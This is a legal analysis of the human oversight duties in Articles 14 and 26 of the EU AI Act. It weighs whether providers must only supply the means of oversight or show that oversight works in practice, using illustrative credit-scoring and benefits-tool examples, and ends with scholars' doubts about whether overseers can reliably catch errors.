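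Recital 91 of the Act counts AI literacy as part of an overseer's competence, but that is not a convincing reason to read the weaker Article 4 as lowering the standard in Article 26. The recital refers to an "adequate" level of literacy, and the legislators left it unchanged. The dates matter more in practice, because until December 2027 the softened Article 4 is the only training duty in the Act that applies to the chain's recruiters.

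### How ready deployers are

The most direct account of deployers' preparations is *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an opinion article by Sharma, a consultancy founder. It is based on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations over a year. Sharma repeatedly found the same five gaps: organisations lacked a full list of their AI systems, written reasons for how they classified them, documents on human oversight, proof of monitoring and log retention, and a plan for incidents.

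Without a list of its AI systems, an organisation cannot assign overseers to the ones it has overlooked. Teams typically named three or four systems at first, and then the human resources department mentioned a screening tool it was trying out. Many deployers also assumed that their supplier was responsible for most of the work under the Act.

For oversight, teams tended to point to an organisational chart. Sharma expects a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the events that call for intervention, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happened. When Sharma asked for the threshold for suspending a system, "the room often goes quiet". Most mid-sized companies had record-keeping policies, but often could not show that these covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs.

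This evidence is limited because the organisations were not a representative sample, Sharma does not say how many had each gap, and a consultant who assesses readiness has a commercial interest in finding problems. Documents are also an imperfect measure of oversight, since a company may have capable reviewers and poor records, or good records and reviewers who approve everything. However, the rules were still due to apply in August 2026 when Sharma wrote, before legislators agreed on the Omnibus that May, so these organisations had good reason to be further ahead.

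Broader figures are less informative about Article 26. According to CIO Dive, an October 2025 report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that nearly a quarter of business professionals were not confident of complying with the EU's growing number of digital rules. The EU has more than 100 such rules, and confidence does not necessarily mean that a company is prepared.

The Commission's guidelines on Article 26 may help, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for them. It does set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product safety law. No survey of deployers from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover how many cases each reviewer handles or how often reviewers overrule the system.

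## The view that Article 14 only requires the means of oversight

An overseer with good training and a working override button may accept every output without looking at it. If Article 14 only requires the means of oversight, the provider has still complied, because it gave the overseer the ability to oversee, and the deployer is responsible for how its staff use that ability. The opposing view is that oversight must be shown to reduce risk in use.

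No industry association, standards body or legal commentator appears to have published a full defence of the view that Article 14 only requires the means of oversight. The complete argument is a reconstruction that combines the parts commentators and compliance guides rely on with further steps drawn from the wording and structure of the Act.

### "Can be" and "enabled"

Article 14(1) requires providers to design systems so that they "can be effectively overseen", which describes a property of the system. Similarly, a car has effective brakes if a driver can stop it within a reasonable distance, even if the driver fails to brake. Parliament's 2023 version omitted "can", but the adopted text includes it.

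Article 14(4) also covers how the provider delivers the system. The provider must supply it in such a way that overseers "are enabled" to do the things listed, which are abilities such as deciding not to use the system. A loan officer who reads a credit score and accepts it has used that ability as much as one who rejects it, so a low rate of overrides does not by itself put the provider in breach.

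Article 14(5) uses stronger language for remote biometric identification, where the oversight measures must "ensure" that the deployer does not act on a match until two people have confirmed it. The legislators evidently knew how to require that a human check take place, and they did so for one kind of system. A supporter of the means reading can infer that for credit scoring or hiring the legislators wanted only to make the check possible.

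*Human oversight of AI systems*, an In Principle commentary by Krzysztof Wojdyło of the law firm Wardyński & Partners, states this position on providers most clearly. He writes that providers only have to build systems that "ensure the possibility of exercising oversight". The Act does not expressly require them to design a system that cannot run unsupervised.

Wojdyło also notes that no article directly requires deployers to ensure effective human oversight of their systems. Article 26(2) could mean only that deployers who choose to have oversight must assign it to competent people. He rejects this interpretation because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which have to describe the oversight measures, and because Article 27 requires some deployers to describe how they implement those measures, which presupposes that they implement them. The means reading depends only on the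 provider having to make oversight possible and the deployer having to carry it out, so it is compatible with his conclusion.

### What the provider controls

Many causes of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, are outside the provider's control. Laux and Ruschemeier list factors that psychologists associate with it, including tiredness, conscientiousness, workload, the complexity of the task, training, accountability for results and the social environment. The provider does control the design of the system and its interface, and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the means reading, but they accept that the factors the provider controls are arguably the ones Article 14(4)(b) addresses.

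In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, written before the Act's formal adoption, Griesel and Matschak (2025) see the same logic in the negotiations. In their account, Parliament had wanted providers to make sure that overseers knew about automation bias, and the negotiators turned this into the general duty of AI literacy. They find the provider's narrower duty sensible because the provider then answers only for people within its own sphere.

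The penalties make this division matter more. A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the provider had to guarantee results, it could face such a fine because a bank had halved its lending team, a decision that Article 26(3) leaves to the bank. The same maximum applies to a bank that breaches Article 26.

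Product safety law supports the same division. The maker of a power saw must fit a suitable guard and explain how to use it, but does not break the law when a workshop takes the guard off. Conformity assessment also takes place before the sale, when the assessor can examine the saw but not how a workshop uses it.

This comparison has limits. Product safety law covers foreseeable misuse, so a saw maker that knows workshops routinely remove an awkward guard may have to design a better one. The AI Act also requires providers to monitor their products after sale and to manage risks throughout the system's life. Supporters of the means reading can accept both duties, because these require the provider to improve the means it supplies but do not make it responsible for every overseer's performance.

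The argument from control does not help a bank that builds a scoring model for its own use. The bank is both provider and deployer, so it controls the screen, the staffing and the targets. It can still rely on the wording of Article 14, but it cannot claim that another organisation caused the failure.

### Certainty before the sale

Providers need to know whether a product complies before they sell it. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes compliance with the high-risk requirements in terms of a quality management system and conformity assessment. A provider can arrange both, but it cannot control how loan officers at a future customer will behave.

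The vagueness of "effective" oversight strengthens this argument. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) says it is challenging to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. A provider can more easily check whether its product has a working override control and a timely warning, although whether such checks prove enough is a separate dispute.

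Industry's public demands for certainty have mostly concerned matters other than how to read Article 14. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, objected in its *Position paper Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) to a framework that depends on technical standards whose availability is uncertain. Its argument concerned deadlines, and it did not propose an interpretation of Article 14. A company that also wants predictable rules has a reason to prefer the means reading, but that is not evidence that FEDIL holds it.

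The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published it on 7 August, with a public enquiry until 7 October. BSI, the British standards body, says on its page *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* that the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. This focus fits a reading of Article 14 as a rule about the product, but a standard for providers could still require them to test their oversight measures on real users.

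Compliance guides come closer in practice to the view that Article 14 only requires the means of oversight. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises the provider's duty as a stop button, control mechanisms and clear outputs, and leaves it to the deployer to provide competent staff. *EU AI Act human oversight* emphasises the word "designed" in Article 14(1). It argues that an organisation cannot comply just by writing a procedure that says a person will check the output, because "the system has to make that check possible". It treats measures the deployer carries out as the provider's responsibility too, because the provider has to identify and explain them.

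These guides are weak authority for what the law means, but companies may well use them to prepare. HumanXAI (2026), another guide, warns of a "compliance trap" in which the provider builds every required feature and the deployer appoints an overseer, but the overseer ignores the warnings because the AI has nearly always been right.

Bauer calls Article 14 a "capability standard", which is more demanding than the means reading, though it sounds similar. He thinks the ability to override declines as the system gets better, presumably because people have less reason to practise their own judgement. An override button that works at delivery would not prove that the overseer still has this ability a year later.

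### What a credit scoring firm would have to deliver

Suppose a firm sells banks a tool that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to miss repayments and proposes approval or refusal. The tool is high-risk under Annex III. The table shows how the means reading applies to the five abilities in Article 14(4).

| Ability | What the firm delivers | What it need not answer for |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | The tool's known weaknesses, such as poor data on self-employed people, and an overview of score patterns | A loan officer who never opens the overview |
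| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training material, and a screen that does not present the score as a verdict | An officer who has seen the material and still trusts every score |
| (c) Interpret the output | The meaning of the score, its margin of error and the main factors behind it | An officer who misreads a clear explanation |
| (d) Override | A control that changes the proposed decision before it reaches the applicant | A manager who discourages overrides |
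| (e) Stop | A halt that also holds decisions waiting to go out | A bank that keeps the tool running despite a known fault |

The tool might underrate self-employed applicants with irregular incomes and mark their files for a closer look. If a bank gives each officer 120 files in an eight-hour day, officers have four minutes per file and may confirm the marked refusals without reading the applicants' accounts. If Article 14 only requires the means of oversight, the firm has complied with it, but the bank may have breached Article 26(2) by failing to give its officers the necessary support.

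But the firm is in breach even on the means reading if the mark appears only after the tool has sent the refusal, or if officers can change a decision only by telephoning the firm. In either case, no officer, however diligent, could intervene in time.

As with the hiring tool, the timing of the review depends on whether people can undo the result. If they can, Wojdyło would allow the deployer to review selected cases afterwards, such as those the affected person contests, and he recommends periodic checks of others. He thinks the overseer needs to see each case before an irreversible result takes effect. His example of such a result comes from a system that monitors several thousand students during an exam and can remove anyone it flags for suspected cheating, who then loses the chance to sit the exam.

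A loan refusal falls between these cases. The bank can reopen the file, but a family that needed a mortgage may have lost the house by then. A firm whose tool handles mortgages would therefore be wise to hold each refusal until an officer has had time to look at it. For small consumer loans, reviewing refusals later might be enough.

The bank can draw on the firm's documents in its fundamental rights impact assessment, but reading Article 14 to require only the means of oversight does not make the firm responsible for the bank's plans for staffing and complaints.

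### Responsibility under other laws

Reading Article 14 as requiring only the means of oversight limits the firm's responsibility under that article, but not under other laws such as the GDPR. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated under the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act and the overseer is aware of automation bias.

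A firm that calculates scores from its own data and sells them to banks, as a credit agency does, may itself be making automated decisions. If the firm only supplies software, the bank will normally be responsible for the data processing because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, someone who only provides a system has no influence over the specific processing.

Civil liability may offer less help to an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused. Bauer points out that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made AI cases easier to prove. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, helps claimants prove defects, but it covers harm such as injury and property damage, not the purely financial loss from a refused loan. Bauer expects that until late 2027 contracts will determine whether an AI system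 has a capable human behind it, if anything does. A bank could ask the firm to promise that officers will catch a certain share of faulty scores, but the applicant would not be a party to that contract.

### Whether the means must work

Laux and Ruschemeier raise the main objection to this view. They acknowledge that the word "enabled" could be read to mean that the provider is not responsible for whether overseers are actually aware of automation bias. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, the requirement is meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures for raising awareness work.

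A supporter's best reply is that "effectively" describes how well the provider must enable people to oversee the system. On this reading, the credit tool meets the standard if a competent officer, following the instructions under normal working conditions, could notice a faulty score and correct it in time. The firm would have to show that its measures make this possible, perhaps in trials before the sale, but not that officers at every bank do it every day.

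This reply answers the charge that the means reading makes "effectively" meaningless, but it abandons the simplest version of the reading. Under it, a stop button, an override control and a sentence about automation bias are not enough if officers cannot use them in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty on automation bias as a mere duty to notify, and the reply does not justify that approach.

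Article 14(2) poses a similar difficulty, because human oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise the risks". Supporters can point to the word "aim", which sets a purpose for the measures but does not guarantee that they will achieve it in every case. Griesel and Matschak interpret the paragraph as requiring any measure to be suitable to help prevent or minimise the risks. On that interpretation, the firm could not rely on a warning in a manual that loan officers never receive, because it cannot reduce any risk.

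Recital 73 is harder to fit with the means reading. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, it says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, "guarantee" that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. The firm cannot guarantee the competence of a bank's employees. Supporters can reply that a recital is not binding by itself, and that Article 26(2) places this duty on the bank. They could also argue that "where appropriate" limits the guarantee to what the provider controls, such as a login that works only after an officer completes the training.

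Data from many customers would be a stronger challenge to the means reading. If officers at one bank ignore the tool's warnings, the cause may be that bank's targets or workload. If officers at twenty banks with different workloads ignore nine out of ten warnings, the most likely cause is the tool's design. A supporter of the means reading can treat this as evidence that the provider never really enabled people to oversee the system, without accepting that the provider owes a particular result.

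The means reading still leaves a gap, because officers may approve faulty refusals out of habit even if the firm has tested its design properly and the bank has given trained officers enough time and authority. In that case, probably neither company has breached its oversight duties. Supporters can answer that the applicant has other protections, since the firm must also meet the requirements on data quality and accuracy, and the bank must suspend the tool if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. But those protections may fail here, because the bank relies partly on the same officers to notice that something is wrong.

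## The view that oversight must work in practice

On this view, a provider complies with Article 14 only if it can show that human oversight reduces risk when people use its system. If loan officers approved the system's faulty loan refusals out of habit, that would count against the provider, even if it had tested its interface and the bank had trained its staff.

Suppose a firm sells city councils a tool that checks housing benefit claims and recommends whether to continue, cut or stop each payment. The tool is high-risk under Annex III, and a caseworker must confirm every recommendation. In the firm's trial before the sale, trained caseworkers caught 16 of 20 faulty recommendations. A year later, a council audits 1,000 live recommendations and finds that 50 were wrong and its caseworkers had corrected only five of them. The caseworkers could override the tool throughout, so the firm has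 probably complied if Article 14 requires only the means of oversight. If it also requires results, oversight that catches 10 per cent of errors, down from 80 per cent in the trial, may no longer be effective.

### Effectiveness as the legal standard

The argument starts from Laux and Ruschemeier's objection to the means reading. If courts and authorities must judge the provider's measures by their effectiveness under Article 14, the provider has to assess whether each measure achieves its goal. If the benefits firm supplies a training video on over-reliance but never checks whether it changes what caseworkers do, nobody can tell whether the video contributes to effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* describes possible checks, ranging from checklists to empirical evaluations.

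Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that awareness of a bias is meant to reduce it, so if caseworkers still over-rely on the tool, this could be evidence that the provider or the deployer has failed in its duty. Such evidence would be hard to obtain, because a single wrong decision rarely proves that bias caused it.

The word "effectively" supports a duty to assess a measure more readily than a duty to succeed. A firm that has never checked the effect of its measures has no basis for calling them effective, but the word does not specify how many of the 50 errors caseworkers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier do not set a figure either. If awareness alone proves insufficient, they would require "proportionate and evidence-based" measures against bias that reflect current research, and "proportionate" leaves room for some errors.

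Two other phrases in the European Commission's consolidated text support the view that oversight must work in practice. Under Article 14(1), people must be able to oversee a system effectively "during the period in which they are in use", so a successful trial before the sale cannot permanently establish that oversight is effective. Article 14(4) begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3". The five abilities it lists therefore serve the basic duty, and a provider could supply all five and still fail to meet that duty.

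The list in Article 14(4) has gaps, so it is hard to accept as a full account of how to implement the basic duty, though a supporter of the means reading can argue that these opening words make it one. As *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out, overseers may need to understand a system's input as much as its output, yet Article 14(4) does not mention input. A caseworker who cannot see that the tool used last year's income is unlikely to notice that its recommendation is wrong.

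Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the Act merges two kinds of law. Product safety law assumes that harm is measurable and compares a product with a baseline of acceptable risk. Fundamental rights law weighs competing interests to give the individual the greatest possible protection. This probably explains part of the disagreement over Article 14, since the means reading fits the first approach and the results reading fits the second. Even if a tool met the baseline on the day of sale, that does little for a family that wrongly loses its housing benefit.

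### Reading the law for its practical effect

The EU law principle of *effet utile*, or practical effect, can also support the results reading. When a provision is open to several interpretations and only one preserves its effectiveness, the Court of Justice prefers that one.

The Court applied this principle in a 1988 case about the French nuclear power station at Cattenom, near the German border. The Euratom Treaty, which governs nuclear energy, obliged member states to give the Commission data on their plans to dispose of radioactive waste, but did not specify when. The Court held that the Commission must receive the data before the national authorities authorise the disposal. Otherwise the Commission's opinion would come too late to have much influence on the decision.

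By the same reasoning, a provider could not meet Article 14 with an override button that nobody has time to use, because the button would do nothing to reduce the risks in Article 14(2). The principle is less helpful against the more demanding version of the means reading, under which a competent overseer must be able to notice and correct errors in normal working conditions. That version also gives Article 14 a practical effect, though it may prevent fewer errors than requiring oversight to work in practice. The principle also does not allow a court to ignore the words "can be" and "enabled", so it does not establish the strictest interpretation of Article 14.

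### Four conditions for effective oversight

Neither Article 14 nor the rest of the Act defines "effective". Sarah Sterz and colleagues from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology proposed a definition in 2024. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. Their view of that purpose draws on Lena Enqvist's 2023 article on the proposed Act, which connected oversight with a "human-centric" approach that aims, among other things, to safeguard individual rights.

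Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer effective if and only if the person meets four conditions. The table applies them to the benefits tool and shows where the Act covers each one.

| Condition | What the caseworker needs | Article 14(4) | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | To be able to change the recommendation or its effects | (d) override, (e) stop | Authority |
| Epistemic access | To know enough about the claim, the tool and the possible remedies | (a) understand and monitor, (b) automation bias, (c) interpret | Competence and training |
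| Self-control | To be able to choose a course of action and carry it out | (b), (d) and (e) | Support, in part |
| Fitting intentions | To want to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |

The controls an overseer needs to have causal power depend on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard an output and report problems to the provider. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or an override that the organisation ignores by default, does not count. If a council's payment software stops a family's benefit whatever the caseworker enters, the caseworker has no causal power.

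Epistemic access requires the overseer to know enough to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response, but does not require perfect knowledge. The overseer may need social or cultural knowledge as well as an understanding of the software. For instance, a caseworker who does not know that farm workers earn most of their income in summer may accept a recommendation based on their July payslips.

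Self-control can fail even in a willing and well-informed person. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. They connect Article 26(2) only with causal power and epistemic access, but its requirement of "necessary support" can reasonably extend to self-control too. For example, a council can help caseworkers pay attention by giving them shorter shifts or more varied work.

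The Act does not deal directly with the overseer's intentions. Some overseers may abuse the role. For example, a racist might override a university's admissions tool whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicts between an overseer's duties are probably more common. A human resources manager may have to correct unfair rankings but also invite only the best candidates, and these tasks can conflict. The benefits caseworker would face a similar conflict if the council set targets for reducing payments.

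Sterz and colleagues see the Act's penalties as an incentive to comply, but the penalties fall mainly on organisations. Constantino (2022), in *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal*, criticised the Commission's draft for not emphasising the responsibilities of overseers themselves. The adopted Act requires deployers to choose suitable overseers but still places no duty on the overseers personally.

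Sterz and colleagues call the first three conditions together moral responsibility, which they distinguish from legal responsibility. A caseworker who had no time to read a file did not meet all three, so on their account it would be wrong to hold that caseworker morally responsible for the mistake. A council that names an overseer mainly to have someone to blame would therefore not have effective oversight.

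This definition only partly supports the view that oversight must work in practice. The paper interprets Article 14(1) as requiring oversight measures to be "capable of achieving" a reduction in risk, which sets a minimum threshold but does not require proof that risk has fallen. However, two of the definition's conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, depend on the individual overseer, so a provider cannot establish before the sale that every future overseer will meet them. The paper also treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. Oversight should be effective enough for its context, but the paper does not try to specify how much is enough. The definition could help an authority find out why the caseworkers missed 45 errors, but not whether catching 30 would have been sufficient.

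### Authority, comprehension and environment

Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law, takes a related approach in a chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she organises the requirements for effective oversight around three markers: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and their working environment.

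Fink's markers of authority and comprehension largely correspond to causal power and epistemic access in the scheme of Sterz and colleagues. The third marker, environment, covers the working conditions that affect attention and motivation. This may make Fink's scheme easier for regulators to apply, because an inspector can count the files on a caseworker's desk and read the council's targets, but cannot observe whether the caseworker has fitting intentions. Like the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, the three markers are compatible with either reading, because a provider could try to make them possible or to demonstrate them in use.

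Fink's distinction between roles is more relevant to what counts as a result. In a podcast about her research, she separates roles that focus on outputs, on process and on accountability. She argues that oversight works best when an organisation defines its goals in advance and gives people tasks they can do well. In her view, people are not good at checking whether an algorithm's outputs are accurate, but they can listen to the person affected, which is itself a procedural safeguard.

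This could change the assessment of the benefits tool. Suppose caseworkers corrected five of the 50 errors by reading files and another 30 by hearing families' objections before the payments stopped. Human oversight would then have prevented 35 wrongful decisions, or 70 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent suggested by the audit of file reviews alone. A fair test of results therefore has to cover the whole process that the provider and the council designed. It also has to consider who is left out, because the remaining 15 families may be the ones least able to object.

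### The comparison with data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, raises a similar problem. The European data protection authorities say in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a token human gesture does not take a decision outside this rule. Human involvement must be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms.

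The *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores supports this stricter approach. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Court of Justice looked at the whole process of granting a loan and treated the score as an automated decision even though the lender had the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. If the benefits caseworkers almost always confirmed the tool's recommendations without looking at the claims, the same reasoning could apply to the council.

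The judgment does not interpret Article 14, however, and Article 22 of the GDPR restricts a type of decision, whereas Article 14 sets requirements for a product. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that meeting the oversight duties does not rule out an automated decision. This seems slightly inconsistent with their strict reading of "effective", since oversight hardly seems effective if the machine still decides. The negotiators also dropped language similar to Article 22 that Parliament had tried to add to Article 14.

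Article 22 of the GDPR gives people only partial protection from decisions that a human merely rubber-stamps. This weakens a possible argument for the means reading, that Article 14 does not have to protect people from such decisions because the GDPR already does. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions where a contract makes them necessary, where EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. A national benefits law could therefore permit rubber-stamped decisions that the GDPR would otherwise prohibit. Article 22 also does not help the customers of a waterworks whose operator ignores the AI system's errors, because adjusting the chlorine dose involves no decision based on their personal data.

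### Whether providers would answer for what they cannot control

The argument from control is also the main objection to the results reading, under which the benefits firm could be punished because a council had halved its number of caseworkers. Laux and Ruschemeier answer by dividing responsibility according to who controls each cause. They consider it plausible to read the deployer's duty in Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers must also make overseers aware of automation bias as far as the deployers control its causes. A council can train its caseworkers, reduce their workload, test candidates for susceptibility to bias and form more diverse teams. The firm would remain answerable for its own product. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because many failures have causes on both sides. Laux and Ruschemeier admit that it is unclear how to separate a breach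 of Article 14(4)(b) from a breach of Article 26(2).

Providers can also influence the results of oversight through design. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, it is accepted automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, researchers found that people and machine together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the set. A provider of a high-risk system could not use this method unchanged, since Article 14(4)(d) requires the overseer to be able to reject every answer in the set. The provider could still offer the set as a suggestion and test whether the benefit remains.

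Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life so that they can evaluate whether it still meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. According to the AI Act Service Desk, deployers must pass relevant information to providers under Article 26(5). A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must take corrective action under Article 20.

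These duties suggest a moderate version of the results reading, in which the provider must treat poor results as evidence and investigate them. If caseworkers at most councils catch 35 of every 50 errors and those at one council catch five, the likely cause is that council's workload or training, and the firm should not be in breach of Article 14. If caseworkers catch about five everywhere, the firm would have to change the design, state a maximum daily caseload in its instructions or narrow the tool's intended purpose. It would be in breach if the cause lay in its product and it did nothing. This version makes the provider responsible only for what it can change, but still goes further than the means reading, because a successful trial before the sale would no longer be enough to excuse poor results in use.

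The moderate version depends on data that a provider may not have. The council may hold the logs, and it has little incentive to report that its own staff miss errors. A small provider with two customers could not usefully compare them. These difficulties mostly disappear when the council develops the tool for its own use, because it controls both the design and the staffing.

A strict rule on results could also encourage poor design. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act's focus on automation bias may lead providers to push overseers towards rejecting too many outputs. If the benefits firm put a warning on every recommendation, caseworkers might correct 40 of the 50 wrong ones but also overturn 200 of the 950 correct ones. Over-reliance would have fallen sharply, but some of the 200 families might later have to repay money they were not entitled to, and others might lose payments they should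 have kept. An authority applying the results reading would have to weigh the harm from both kinds of error, as with the recruiter's overrides of the hiring tool.

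## The view that human oversight cannot carry this weight

Supporters of the means reading and the results reading both assume that people can catch a machine's errors if they have suitable tools, training and time. Some researchers doubt this and argue that legislators and companies treat the presence of an overseer as a reason to use systems that they should improve or abandon.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

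Much of this scepticism draws on *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), a University of Michigan study of 41 documents from around the world. These were 23 proposed or adopted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, court rulings and other papers on controversial American tools that assess criminal defendants or families under investigation for child neglect.

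Twenty of the documents, including the GDPR, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. A Canadian directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, and Green included the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act in this group.

He concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies asks of them. An agency can avoid a rule against solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving people discretion often makes decisions worse. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times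 as often as the matches actually were.

The policies that call for "meaningful" oversight suggest that the person overseeing an algorithm must be able to overrule it, understand it and avoid depending on it. Article 14(4) sets similar requirements. Green argues that people tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases, that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that over-reliance persists after training. If he is right, a provider could enable every ability listed in Article 14(4) without making its system safer.

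The evidence is more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Many of the studies were experiments, and much of the field evidence came from American courts. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of its errors. He also leaves open how far better design could help, for example by having people decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

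### Checking a machine that is usually right

Green's doubts about training and design rest on an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the machine.

Suppose the housing benefit tool only decides whether a family qualifies, and it is wrong in 50 of 1,000 claims. Caseworkers deciding alone would be wrong in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, they will disagree with it on 140 claims, and the tool will be right in 95 of those. Caseworkers who always followed their own judgement would make twice as many errors as the tool. They can improve on it only if they can recognise the disagreements where it is wrong, for instance because they know that a family's income has just changed. That gives the council a reason to direct them to cases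 where they have information the tool lacks.

Green also thinks legislators want two incompatible things, the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. It upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green replies that the tool is useless if it cannot change any sentence, and that if it can, the judge's discretion does not remove doubts about its accuracy.

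### False security and misplaced blame

According to Green, human oversight policies also make flawed systems look acceptable. A council can answer criticism of a poor benefits tool by saying that a caseworker confirms every decision, and then leave the tool as it is. He argues that officials who expect staff to often overrule an algorithm should improve it or stop using it. Even perfect overseers could not fix a system that is unjust when it works accurately, such as one that expands surveillance of a minority.

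When something goes wrong, the overseer can be blamed because they are closest to the mistake. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose and supplied the system.

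Green cites Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article on "moral crumple zones". Elish compares a human operator, who takes the blame when the wider system fails, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The risk is greatest where the design leaves the operator almost no chance to act. In 2018, a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its operator to take over only 0.2 seconds before the collision. An attentive operator might have braked earlier, but the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to become complacent.

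The AI Act places its duties and fines mainly on organisations, but it does not protect overseers from discipline by their employer. A log might show that a caseworker confirmed a wrongful refusal at 4.10 p.m. but not that it was the caseworker's 120th file of the day. A council that wanted to assign responsibility fairly would have to record workloads as well as decisions. Green would not let leaders blame staff if the leaders had adopted a system without evidence that staff could oversee it, though he would not make staff immune.

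### Justifying a system before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which a public agency justifies both the system and the human oversight of it before using the system, and the public or an elected body then approves or rejects the plan. He does not propose letting algorithms run alone.

The agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the system is, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Checking whether a family's income is below a fixed limit needs little discretion, so a well-tested algorithm could do most of the checking, and too much human involvement might add errors. Deciding whether a family's hardship justifies an exceptional payment needs much more discretion, and if the algorithm is also unreliable, Green would leave that decision entirely to people. Where the two considerations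 conflict, people would decide alone unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

These tests would start in a laboratory with members of the public, because such trials are quick and harm nobody. The agency would then test the people who do the job, and after adoption it would keep monitoring how they used the algorithm. Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval: it requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

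The adopted AI Act contains parts of this scheme.

| What Green would require | Closest rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Exclude unacceptable uses | Bans on nine practices, while hiring, credit scoring and many police uses remain lawful |
| Ask whether the decision needs human discretion | No direct equivalent |
| Show that the algorithm is trustworthy | Requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, which most Annex III providers assess themselves |
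| Test whether people can oversee it | Testing against all the high-risk requirements, with no express duty to run trials with overseers |
| Monitor how staff use it | A duty on deployers to monitor the system, but no express duty to track overrides |
| Obtain public approval | No approval, though public authorities must register their use |

The main difference is the burden of proof. Green would presume that oversight is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. The Act requires a provider to show that its system meets Article 14, but supporters of the means reading would accept evidence about the system's features. Green's scheme is also harder to apply to a private employer, which has no electorate to approve its choice of hiring tool.

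### Institutions built on distrust

A legal scholar at Oxford, Johann Laux, also starts from the fallibility of overseers but wants to organise institutions around it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, borrows an idea from democratic theory. Voters can trust a government more readily because elections, courts and the separation of powers assume that officials may fail or abuse their position. Laux argues that AI oversight should rest on the same assumption, since overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He proposes six principles, mainly for public institutions:

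- **Justification.** The institution explains why it uses the system and supports its form of oversight with evidence.
- **Periodical mandates.** Auditors rotate, so that they do not depend on repeat business from one developer.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide together, because any one of them may be biased or corruptible.
- **Limited competence.** Institutions check one another, so that no single body accumulates too much power.
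- **Justiciability and accountability.** People affected by a decision can appeal or go to court.
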